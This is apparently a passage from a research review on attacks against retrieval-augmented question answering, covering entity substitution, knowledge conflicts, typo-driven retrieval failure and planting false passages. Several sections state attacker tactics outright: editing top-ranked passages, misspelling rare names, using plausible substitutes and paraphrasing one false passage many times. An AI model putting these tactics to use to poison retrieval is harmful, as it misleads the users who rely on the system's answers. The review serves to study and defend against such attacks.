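### Why the ratio fell with many passages

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, which can read 100 passages at once. They replaced the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it, again using a random substitute of the same type. The table shows results for readers given the same number of passages in training and testing. The recall figures are for the unedited passages.

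| Passages per question | Natural Questions, recall | Natural Questions, memorisation ratio | TriviaQA, recall | TriviaQA, memorisation ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 8.5% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reader's training. When the reader trains with one passage per question, that passage lacks the answer about half the time on Natural Questions, so the reader has to learn to answer from memory. With 100 passages, the answer is nearly always there to copy. The number of passages at test time matters much less. A reader trained on 100 passages and tested on one had a ratio of only 1.5%.

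The original RAG model, which reads each passage separately, had a ratio of 15.3% with five passages, compared with 4.8% for Fusion-in-Decoder. Chen and colleagues think that reading the passages together discourages answering from memory. But the RAG model's retriever also had lower recall (62.5% against 72.9%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading the passages together.

Low memorisation is not a defence when the attacker has altered every relevant passage, because it means the reader usually gives the false name or some other wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also warned that the low ratios might not hold for models with much more parametric knowledge than theirs.

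### Altering only some of the passages

An attacker can rarely alter every passage that contains the answer. If some are left unchanged, the passages contradict one another as well as the reader model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls the first inter-context conflict and the second context-memory conflict.

On Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of the 100 retrieved passages contained the answer. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a substitute in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of these passages. When they altered a random half, the system still gave the original answer more often than the substitute, in 52% of responses against 25%. On TriviaQA, where an average of 21.5 passages contained the answer, the figures were 59% and 15%.

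If the reader only counted passages, it should favour neither answer when the passages are evenly split. Chen and colleagues conclude that it used parametric knowledge to break the tie. In support of this, when the reader gave one of the two answers, it gave the original more often if that answer had appeared in the training data (71%) than if it had not (62%). But 62% is well above half, so memorised training answers cannot be the whole explanation.

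The reader was also more likely to keep its original answer because the test included only questions it had answered correctly before the edits, and because some random substitutes made no sense, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" as the opponent of a football team.

Chen and colleagues tried more realistic substitutes on 55 questions whose answers change over time, using the most recent answer as the replacement. With three quarters of the passages altered, the system gave the realistic substitute as its answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a random one. The difference was only about 3 points on 448 ambiguous questions, where the substitute was the answer to another reading of the question, so the evidence for a large effect comes from very few examples.

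### Which passages the attacker alters

The choice of passages had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues changed about 8% of the reader's answers by altering a random quarter of the answer-bearing passages, and about 30% by altering the top-ranked quarter. The result was similar whether they ranked passages by the retriever's score or by the reader's attention to them (a measure of how strongly each passage feeds into the first word of the answer).

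They then reversed the test, leaving only the most-attended passages intact and altering all the others.

| Passages left intact | Natural Questions, original answer | Natural Questions, substitute | TriviaQA, original answer | TriviaQA, substitute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.3% | 33.1% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 12.4% | 66.4% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 77.1% | 12.7% |

With three passages left intact on Natural Questions, the system still gave its original answer in 69% of cases. That meant altering about 14 of the 17 passages that contained the answer, on average. Altering only the top-ranked quarter, about four passages, changed about as many answers. The comparison is rough because these are averages and some questions have only a handful of passages that contain the answer, but it suggests that an attacker who can make only a few edits should choose the highest-ranked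 passages.

An attacker needs access to the reader to measure attention, but retrieval scores worked about as well, and an attacker could estimate those with a similar retriever. The result also means that having many correct passages offers little protection if the reader relies on the few that an attacker has altered.

Relevance to the question may also explain why readers sometimes favour text written by a language model. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, gave a Fusion-in-Decoder reader both retrieved passages and passages that a model had generated without retrieval. When the two conflicted, the reader tended to follow the generated ones. For example, a retrieved passage correctly named Rhona Mitra as the actor who plays Charlotte in season 4 of the television series *The Strain*, but the reader answered Alexandra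 Breckenridge, the name in the generated passage. Zhang and colleagues note that generated text is usually closer to the question than retrieved text. Nobody had designed these passages to mislead, so a passage written as an attack might be even more effective.

### Edits that leave the name but remove its support

Chen and colleagues edited verbs to test whether the reader still gives an answer when the passage contains it but no longer supports it. They changed "won" to "did not win", "might win" or "will win", or had a language model fill in a different verb, such as "lost". The reader should stop giving the answer after any of these changes.

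These edits mostly did not change the reader's answers. The table covers only questions for which the program edited every sentence containing the answer, and shows how often the reader still gave that answer.

| Edit | One passage | 100 passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negation | 74.7% | 71.3% |
| Possibility | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| Future tense | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Verb chosen by a model | 87.0% | 84.7% |

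Only about 15% of the questions with 100 passages met this condition, because the program could not edit sentences without a suitable verb. For those questions, even negation left the answer unchanged in seven cases out of ten. The reader apparently picked a name or date of the right type near the question's words, largely regardless of what the sentence meant. An attacker would therefore have gained little by denying the correct answer and much more by replacing the name.

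### Language models and the plausibility of the false answer

The readers in these experiments were trained on thousands of questions with retrieved passages. A general language model has no such training, and has more knowledge stored in its parameters that could contradict a false passage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six language models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without a document and then with one in which the researchers had changed the answer.

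The table covers cases in which the model's own answer was correct and the document was false.

| Model | Followed the document | Kept its own answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

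When given a false document, GPT-4o abandoned its own correct answer more often than Claude Sonnet did, although GPT-4o ranked highest on a popular leaderboard of chat models at the time. Ability on general tasks did not predict how well a model resisted a false document.

Wu and colleagues varied how far the false answer was from the truth. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or absurdly. The further the altered answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. For example, the footballer Ivan Rybovalov was born in Simferopol. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave his birthplace as Sevastopol, another city in Crimea, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". The figures in the table average over subtle and absurd edits, so an attacker who used only believable ones could expect the model to adopt the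 false answer more often.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens when the model had no document. They fitted a straight line to each set of questions and found that the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence. A rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore lower the rate by 8 to 36 points. False passages should work best on questions the model answers with low confidence, which are also the questions where it most needs retrieval.

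GPT-4 followed the document less often when the operator's prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when the prompt told it to rely strictly on the text. But a model invited to use its own judgement may also ignore correct information in a document when its own answer is wrong.

Newer models still abandon correct answers when given false facts. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B questions with Wikidata facts in which they had replaced the correct answer, and allowed the models to use their own knowledge. On questions that the models could answer correctly without context, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time with the false facts, and Llama 12.0%.

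A system that loses the correct answer may decline to answer rather than repeat the false one. In a related analysis, Llama gave a wrong answer in only 19.9% of these cases and declined to answer in most of the rest. An attacker there would have succeeded in stopping the system from answering, but not in making it give a particular false answer. These rates come from lists of facts without the surrounding prose of a retrieved passage, so they may not carry over directly.

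Replacing only some of the names in a document can make it harder for a model than replacing all of them. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reasoning tasks over documents, replacing between 0% and 100% of the names with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards 50%, then partly recovered. When every name is invented, the model has learned nothing about them that could contradict the document. When only some are replaced, the document still contains familiar people and places, but its claims about them conflict with what the model learned. An attacker who changes one name in a Wikipedia article creates this kind of conflict.

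### How the number of conflicting passages matters

Wu and colleagues also tested the false document alongside four other documents similar to the question. GPT-4o followed the false document in 38.3% of cases, compared with 58.2% when it was the only document, and kept its own correct answer in 53.5% instead of 35.5%. Claude Opus changed much less, following the false document in 23.7% of cases instead of 28.7%.

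The added documents also lowered accuracy when the original document was correct, from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus. Wu and colleagues chose the added documents for their similarity to the question and did not control whether they supported the true answer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of contradicting the false document from the effect of making it a smaller share of the text.

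In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) controlled how many documents supported each side of a question. He collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, or about nine per question. He then added up to ten documents that opposed a model's initial answer, one at a time, using either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Average number needed, distinct | Average number needed, paraphrases |
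|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The averages in the last two columns cover only answers that changed. Distinct documents changed answers sooner, but paraphrases eventually changed more answers overall. A second paraphrase of the same document adds no independent evidence, so a careful person would learn almost nothing from it. For an attacker, rewording one false passage several times is much easier than inventing several independent ones.

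Opposing evidence weakened this effect. When Naphade started each model with one document on each side, changing an answer took more additional documents, and fewer answers changed overall. Distinct documents then influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, but some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain tests. In open-domain question answering, a single retrieved passage with the correct answer may therefore weaken the influence of repeated copies of a passage with a false answer, though not reliably.

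Larger models changed their answers less in response to documents. Naphade fitted a curve to results from ten Llama and Qwen models, in which a model with ten times as many parameters shifted its probabilities by about 20% less. The curve explained less than half of the variation, so model size predicts the size of the shift only weakly. Longpre and colleagues found a trend in the same direction for T5 in 2021, although they trained their reader models and measured something different.

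Naphade's questions were about disputed matters, such as whether the diamond industry helps development in mining regions, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error. The models also did not choose between several names, because they could only reply yes or no.

### How the order of the passages matters

Fusion-in-Decoder's output doesn't depend on the order of its passages, but order may affect a language model that reads them all in one prompt. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it.

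| Documents supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% |
| Correct first, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect first, then correct | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of two documents, one correct and one incorrect, changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. Every model was more accurate with the correct document first. Phi-4's accuracy dropped from 84.7% to 65.3% when the incorrect document came first, while Qwen3.5-9B's dropped only from 83.6% to 81.5%. Even with the correct document first, the models were on average about as accurate as with no documents.

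Other experiments also found that order matters for some models and not others. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which gave models sources of differing reliability, Llama models favoured earlier sources by a wide margin, while Gemma models and o3-mini were mostly unaffected. All the models made some errors in both orders, so order was not the only cause of errors. Naphade found a smaller effect, with Llama-3.1-70B 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

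If a system orders the passages in its prompt by rank, a false passage that ranks first also gets the most favourable position with these models. Shuffling the passages would remove that systematic advantage, but would sometimes move a correct passage out of first place.

### Confidence and abstention

If a system's confidence fell when its passages conflicted, it could limit the damage by declining to answer in those cases. In Longpre and colleagues' single-passage experiment, the edit lowered the reader's confidence on about 74% of questions close to its training data. Chen and colleagues gave the reader 100 passages and altered a random half of those that contained the answer. The reader's probability for the correct answer fell in only 49.7% of Natural Questions cases, about the rate expected by chance, and in 70.4% of TriviaQA cases.

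Later language models can be confidently wrong for the same reason. Han and colleagues found that the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.057 when it had only the correct document and 0.456 when it had only the incorrect one. With the incorrect document, the models were 2.1 points less accurate on the quarter of questions they were most confident about than on all the questions.

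Chen and colleagues trained a separate program, a calibrator, to decide when the reader should abstain. They used three kinds of conflict as training data: random names substituted into half of the passages containing the answer, passages for different interpretations of an ambiguous question, and passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia. The table shows how often the calibrator's decisions were correct.

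| Calibrator trained on | Tested on random names | Tested on ambiguous questions | Tested on different dates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random names | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Different dates | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

The calibrator trained on random names detected them almost perfectly but did badly on the other two kinds of conflict. Random names may leave obvious traces that realistic conflicts do not, such as a person's name where the sentence calls for a team. Training on ambiguous questions worked better for detecting conflicts between dates, although that test set was very small. An attacker could expect the calibrator to miss many edits of a kind it had not seen in training.

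Han and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2026. They combined model confidence with a detector trained to recognise confidently wrong answers. With only the incorrect document present, this raised accuracy by 20.4 points over confidence alone on the half of questions that the system answered. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, and in deployment the arrangement is not known in advance. When only the incorrect document was present, a detector trained on other arrangements separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

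Even a reliable conflict detector would not show which side is correct. Pham Van and Tran set this out with Bayes' rule. Given a conflict K and some evidence E, the odds that the context is right (R_c) rather than the model's own answer (R_m) are:

$$\log\frac{P(R_c\mid E,K)}{P(R_m\mid E,K)}=\log\frac{P(R_c\mid K)}{P(R_m\mid K)}+\log\frac{P(E\mid R_c,K)}{P(E\mid R_m,K)}$$

The first term on the right is the base rate, or how often each source is correct when they disagree. The second is what the evidence adds, which is zero if a signal is equally likely whichever source is correct.

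Pham Van and Tran tested one such signal, the difference between the model's word probabilities with and without the context. The signal was somewhat larger for false context than for true context, so it gave some warning of a problem. With false context, however, it averaged 0.375 when Llama's own answer was correct and 0.367 when it was incorrect, too small a difference to indicate whether that answer was a safe replacement.

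That leaves the base rate, which an attacker can change. Suppose the retrieved text was correct in 60% of past conflicts and the model's own answer in 30%, so the system favours the text by two to one. If an attacker then alters passages on one subject until the text is right in only 20% of conflicts there and the model in 60%, the odds become three to one in favour of the model's answer. A system using the old figures would still favour the altered text.

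## How do small changes of wording affect which passages are retrieved?

The attacks described so far add a false name or a distractor to the reader model's input. A change of wording can cause a wrong answer without adding any claim, if it pushes the passages that contain the answer out of the top-k results. This often happens by accident, when people mistype a question, use a different word from the one in the passage, or ask about someone who rarely appears in the retriever's training data.

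### Why a typo moves a dense vector

Before BERT processes a question, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list of common words and word fragments, and BERT looks up a starting vector for each token. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information", which is a single token. The misspelling "infromation" is not on the list, so the tokeniser splits it into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". BERT then starts from four vectors that have little to do with information, which changes the vector it computes for the whole question.

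A single typo matters because questions are short. The questions Zhuang and Zuccon tested averaged seven tokens, and about three quarters of the typos changed two or three of them. The more tokens a typo changed, the further the question's vector moved and the worse the ranking became. Some typos do little harm. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "robustnessd", which keeps both tokens of "robustness" and only adds a "d".

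With BM25, a misspelt question word usually matches nothing, so its whole contribution to the score disappears. The size of the loss depends on the word's weight. In a common version of the formula, N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word:

$$\text{idf}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

In a collection of 21 million passages, a surname that occurs in ten of them has a weight of 14.5, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A typo in "was" therefore has almost no effect on which passages are retrieved, but a typo in the surname removes the word that best identifies the right ones.

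Replacing a query word with a synonym that the passage does not contain lowers the passage's BM25 score as much as misspelling the word does. The synonym should change a dense retriever's query vector much less than a typo would, because dense retrievers learn similar vectors for words with similar meanings.

### How much typos cost

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, misspelt one word in each of 6,980 questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing searches with 8.8 million passages. They inserted, deleted or replaced a letter, or swapped two neighbouring ones. They scored each retriever by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/10 if tenth, and 0 if it ranks lower.

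The dense retriever's average fell 52%, from 0.296 to 0.141, but was still higher than BM25's, which fell 36%, from 0.187 to 0.120. A reranker could not make up for the loss, because it only reorders the passages the retriever has found, and the dense retriever's recall fell from 94.0% to 71.2% even with 1,000 passages per question.

BM25's advantage in this test probably depended on where the typos fell, since some were in unimportant words. When Zhuang and Zuccon misspelt only words outside a standard list of stopwords (very common words such as "the") in a 2022 test, BM25 lost 49% and their own BERT retriever lost 58%. Two dense retrievers with more elaborate training, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, lost 39% and 44%, so word matching was not always the more robust method.

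Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured how retrieval on Natural Questions depends on which words are misspelt, giving each eligible word a 20% chance of a typo. Their dense retriever's recall at 20 was 78.2% on correctly spelt questions and 64.0% when the typos fell on random words. It dropped to 55.5% when they misspelt only words other than stopwords, and to 53.4% when they misspelt only phrases that also occurred in the correct passage, which were mostly names. Typos also did more damage in words that were rare in the training questions. An attacker who can alter a question before it reaches the system would therefore do best to misspell names.

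### Training against typos

The simplest remedy is to train the retriever on misspelt questions as well as correct ones. In 2021, Zhuang and Zuccon gave each training question a 50% chance of a typo. Typos then lowered the dense retriever's score by 27% instead of 52%, and its score on correct questions did not fall. The test set also contained a genuine typo, "sydeny climate", for which the original retriever did not return the relevant passage in its top 1,000. The retrained one ranked it 127th, which would still be too low for a reader that receives 100 passages.

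Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a contrastive loss, a training penalty that falls as the vector of a question q moves closer to that of its misspelt version q⁺ and further from those of other questions q⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,q^{+})}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,q^{+})}+\sum_i e^{\text{sim}(q,q^{-}_i)}}$$

When the typos were in phrases that the question shared with the correct passage, training on misspelt questions raised recall at 20 from 53.4% to 66.1%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 67.3%, still about 11 points below the score for correctly spelt questions. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also tested the original retriever with the misspelt words deleted. It did worse than the retrained one, especially when the deleted words were important, so the retrained retriever had not simply learned to ignore misspelt words.

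In 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon tried a method they call self-teaching. For each training question, the retriever scores a list of passages twice, once with the correct spelling and once with a typo, and turns each set of scores into shares that add up to 1. The training penalty measures the difference between the two sets of shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}=\sum_p s_{\text{typo}}(p)\,\log\frac{s_{\text{typo}}(p)}{s_{\text{correct}}(p)}$$

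Suppose the correctly spelt question gives two passages shares of 0.8 and 0.2, but the misspelt one gives them 0.5 each. The penalty is 0.22, and it falls to zero when the shares match. Training holds the correctly spelt question's shares fixed, so the misspelt question's shares move towards them. A second penalty trains the retriever to identify relevant passages, since two identical rankings could both be wrong.

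They also replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds one vector for each word from its letters and so never splits a misspelling into unrelated fragments. The table shows mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Correct spelling | One typo | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 49% |
| BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% |
| BERT, trained on typos | 0.325 | 0.215 | 34% |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 31% |
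| CharacterBERT | 0.327 | 0.159 | 51% |
| CharacterBERT, trained on typos | 0.331 | 0.251 | 24% |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 19% |

CharacterBERT alone helped little, so the tokeniser was only part of the problem. An operator who switched to it would also have to recompute the vector of every passage in the collection, because using CharacterBERT for the questions and ordinary BERT for the passages gave significantly worse results.

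Artificial typos may differ from those people make, so Zhuang and Zuccon also tested 60 misspelt questions from a real search log and their corrected versions. They used nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. The misspellings reduced BM25's score from 0.527 to 0.212 and the BERT retriever's from 0.722 to 0.283, or about 60% each. The score of CharacterBERT with self-teaching fell from 0.706 to 0.473.

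A good spell checker did better than any of this training. When Microsoft's commercial checker processed the questions first, the ordinary BERT retriever scored 0.716 on the real misspelt questions, almost as high as on the corrected ones. A simple rule-based checker reached only 0.475 and also changed words that were already right, which lowered the retriever's mean reciprocal rank on correctly spelt MS MARCO questions from 0.325 to 0.276. False corrections are a particular risk with new words. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of "agentic", which existing spell checkers often flag.

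### Rare names

Early dense retrievers also had trouble with correctly spelt names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in Wikidata. It covers 24 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with up to 1,000 questions for each. Questions of the same kind differ only in the name, as in "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table shows recall at 20 for BM25 and two versions of Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever.

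| Questions | Dense, trained on Natural Questions | Dense, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| Who is [name] married to? | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| Who is [name]'s child? | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |

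Sciavolino and colleagues grouped names by how many links they had within Wikipedia. The dense retriever did well on the most common names but much worse on rarer ones, while BM25's results varied less. This fits how BM25 weights words, since a rare surname counts for more than the rest of the question combined.

The dense retriever could find names that were absent from its training data. After Sciavolino and colleagues trained it on up to 8,000 birthplace questions, its recall on other birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, although the training and test facts had no tokens in common. Training on a paraphrase, "What is the birthplace of [name]?", worked equally well, at 74.7%. For questions about headquarters and creators, training on a paraphrase gave results about 4 points lower than training on the exact wording. Rephrasing a question therefore had little effect once the retriever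 had been trained on that type of question.

Most of the problem lay in the passage vectors. Retraining only the passage network raised recall on birthplace questions to 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the question network. When Sciavolino and colleagues plotted the passage vectors, those for birthplace questions were close together before retraining and farther apart afterwards. If passages about different people's births have nearly the same vector, a retriever can find passages about births but can't pick out the one about the right person.

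The improvement did not carry over well to other questions. Training on birthplace questions lowered recall on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8% and raised the EntityQuestions average only to 56.2%. Mixing in questions from Natural Questions kept recall on that dataset at 70.8%, but the EntityQuestions average then fell to 47.4%, lower than before the training.

Combining dense retrieval with word matching worked better. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) trained a second dense retriever to imitate word matching and combined it with the ordinary one. Recall at 20 on EntityQuestions rose from 56.6% to 73.6%. Combining the ordinary dense retriever with BM25 gave 73.3%. (These averages count every question equally, so they differ slightly from those of Sciavolino and colleagues.) A combination is less likely to help with a misspelt name, which harms both methods.

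Questions about rare names may also be easier targets for an attacker who plants false passages. A dense retriever may rank the true passages poorly, leaving less evidence against the false one. The reader model is also likely to be less confident in its own answer. In the *ClashEval* experiments, models were easier to mislead when their confidence was low.

### When a small edit changes the answer

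A typo should not change which passages a system retrieves, but some one-word edits should. For example, removing the "2" from a question about where *Pet Sematary 2* was filmed changes the correct answer from Georgia to Maine. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) tested whether systems distinguish between questions that differ by such edits.

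The researchers started from questions in the Natural Questions training set, which their retriever had already learned. They used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, to generate similar questions with different answers, then checked its answers against Google's highlighted results and had crowdworkers handle the rest. This produced 2,293 questions that differed from the originals by an average of 1.18 words. In more than a fifth of them, the edit replaced a word with its opposite. Another 1,050 questions, which differed by an average of 2.39 words, came from AmbigQA, a dataset that rewrites ambiguous questions to make them specific.

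| Measure | Natural Questions test set | Generated edits | AmbigQA edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25, recall at 20 | 64.5% | 61.7% | 48.8% |
| Dense retriever, recall at 20 | 81.2% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| Exact match with 20 passages from the dense retriever | 49.1% | 29.3% | 21.9% |

About 70% of the passages the dense retriever returned were the same for the original and the edited question. It was trained to compare questions with passages, not with other questions, so its training did not directly teach it to separate two questions that looked almost the same. Some overlap is legitimate, since one article about a film series might answer both questions, and less overlap did not always mean better results.

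They regard retrieval as the bottleneck, but their figures suggest that the reader model also contributed to the errors. On the generated edits, recall fell by 8 points and exact match by about 20. Dividing exact match by recall gives a rough estimate of how often the reader answered correctly when the retrieved passages contained the answer. This was about 60% on the ordinary test set, 40% on the generated edits and 33% on the edits from AmbigQA. The reader was a Fusion-in-Decoder model trained on Natural Questions, so it may have repeated the answer it had memorised for the original question. Scoring may also explain part of the gap, because the generated questions had an average of 1.18 accepted answers, compared with 1.79 on the ordinary test set.

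To improve the retriever, the researchers again used a contrastive loss, treating paraphrases as matches and edited questions with different answers as mismatches. They produced the paraphrases by translating each question into another language and back, and took the edited questions from a large machine-written collection. Exact match with 20 passages rose from 29.3% to 31.1% on the generated edits and from 21.9% to 22.8% on those from AmbigQA, with almost no change on the ordinary test set. Most of the gain on the generated edits came from the contrastive loss, since adding the edited questions to the training data without it gave only 29.5%. On the AmbigQA edits, training without the loss did slightly better, at 23.1%. The loss helped retrieval more consistently, raising recall at 20 by about a point on both sets, whereas training on the edited questions without it lowered recall on both.

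Training against typos teaches a retriever to give nearly identical questions the same vector, whereas this training teaches it to separate some of them. The two aims can conflict because a typo can produce another real word, as when replacing one letter turns "apple" into "apply". A retriever that learned to ignore every small difference would do worse on edited questions, so retrievers need examples of both kinds.

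### Errors in the passages

A typo should usually do less harm in a passage than in a question. With the BM25 settings used earlier, misspelling one of a passage's two mentions of "Obama" lowers the word's contribution to the score by less than a third, while misspelling the only "Obama" in the question removes that contribution entirely. A 100-word passage also has far more tokens than a question, so changing two or three of them should move a dense retriever's vector less. But a typo in a passage stays in the collection and can affect every question the passage would answer, rather than just one search.

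An attacker would therefore need to find a harmful combination of errors to do serious damage. *GARAG* (2024) uses a genetic search to find one. It creates many versions of a passage with small character errors, keeps the most damaging ones, and combines and alters them to produce the next set. The search has two objectives, which measure the errors' effects on the retriever's ranking and on the reader's answer.

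A misspelt version of a passage can do well on one objective and fail on the other. If the errors push the passage out of the top-k, the system loses a passage containing the answer, but the reader never receives the misspelt text. The errors can impair the reader only if the passage stays near the top. Xu and colleagues group GARAG with attacks that rely on natural-looking, highly ranked text. As with entity substitution, other passages that give the correct answer could limit the damage.

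Newer test methods separate these effects. *RARE* (2025) removes the answer from some documents while leaving the other wording unchanged, and rewords others by translating them into another language and back, which keeps the answer. A retriever should rank the reworded documents higher. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) inserts off-topic sentences or fragments of code either before the system divides a document into passages or after it retrieves them. Only the earlier insertion tests the retriever, but it also moves the boundaries between passages, so a harmless sentence could separate an answer from the name it belongs to.

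### Do newer retrievers have the same weaknesses?

The scores above come from tests of BM25 and BERT-based retrievers between 2021 and 2023. Current embedding models differ from these retrievers in size and training data, so their scores may drop by different amounts.

Retrievers still seem to handle rare names poorly. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that giving a retriever outside knowledge about people, places and organisations improves its results for the less common ones. That knowledge would add little if newer retrievers already handled rare names well.

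The case is less clear for typos. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* argues that they should still matter, because current systems also split text into tokens. It tests questions with typos in 10% or 25% of their words, using letters close together on a keyboard. *EmoRAG* (2025) gives stronger evidence that small changes can still mislead retrieval. Its attack redirects retrieval by adding minor symbols, and it outperformed the attacks it was compared with, including one that planted passages similar in meaning to the question.

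## How many false passages must be planted to change an answer?

A single planted passage can be enough, and in some tests five per question have misled systems over 90% of the time. The number needed depends on two conditions that *PoisonedRAG* derives for any attack of this kind. A planted passage must rank in the top-k for the question, and it must then lead the reader model to the attacker's answer.

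### How planted passages displace correct ones

Because k is fixed, every planted passage that enters the top k pushes another passage out. Suppose k is 5 and the correct answer appears in the passages ranked 1, 3 and 5. If two planted passages take the top two places, the passages that ranked 4 and 5 drop out, and the reader receives two correct passages and two false ones. If three planted passages take the top three places, only the original top two remain, and the reader receives one correct passage and three false ones.

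If C(j) is the number of correct passages among the original top j, then m planted passages at the top outnumber the correct ones when

$$m>C(k-m)$$

In the example, C(3) is 2 and C(2) is 1, so two planted passages produce a tie and three produce a majority. If k were 50, three planted passages would push out only the passages ranked 48 to 50, and most of the correct evidence would remain.

Whether false passages outnumber correct ones is only a rough guide to whether the answer will change, because reader models don't give every passage equal weight. Chen and colleagues' models relied mostly on a few highly ranked passages. Planting passages still has an advantage over editing them, because each planted passage can also push a correct one out of the retrieved set.

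### False versions of real paragraphs

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CONTRAQA*, measured how the damage grows with the number of false passages when there is no retriever. For each paragraph they took from SQuAD, crowdworkers wrote one false version, and a program made others by replacing one or more phrases in every sentence. The reader scored each paragraph separately and returned the answer it was most confident in, so it had to be more confident in the answer from the true paragraph than in those from all the false ones.

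The table gives exact match scores for RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model fine-tuned on SQuAD. It scored 87.3 when given only the true paragraph.

| Added paragraphs | One added | Four added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random paragraphs | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Continuations written by GPT-2 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| One phrase replaced per sentence | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| Three phrases replaced per sentence | 77.5 | 66.6 |
| Rewritten by a person | 72.0 | not tested |

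One paragraph rewritten by a person did more damage than four that the program had changed lightly. People also changed less of the text. One crowdworker added "but Sunday" to a statement that Nikola Tesla worked every day. Four continuations by GPT-2, an early language model, did about as much damage as four random paragraphs, probably because they drifted off topic and contradicted little.

These figures understate what a determined attacker could do, because the false paragraphs weren't written to change the answer to a particular question. Many of the edits probably left the answer to the test question unchanged.

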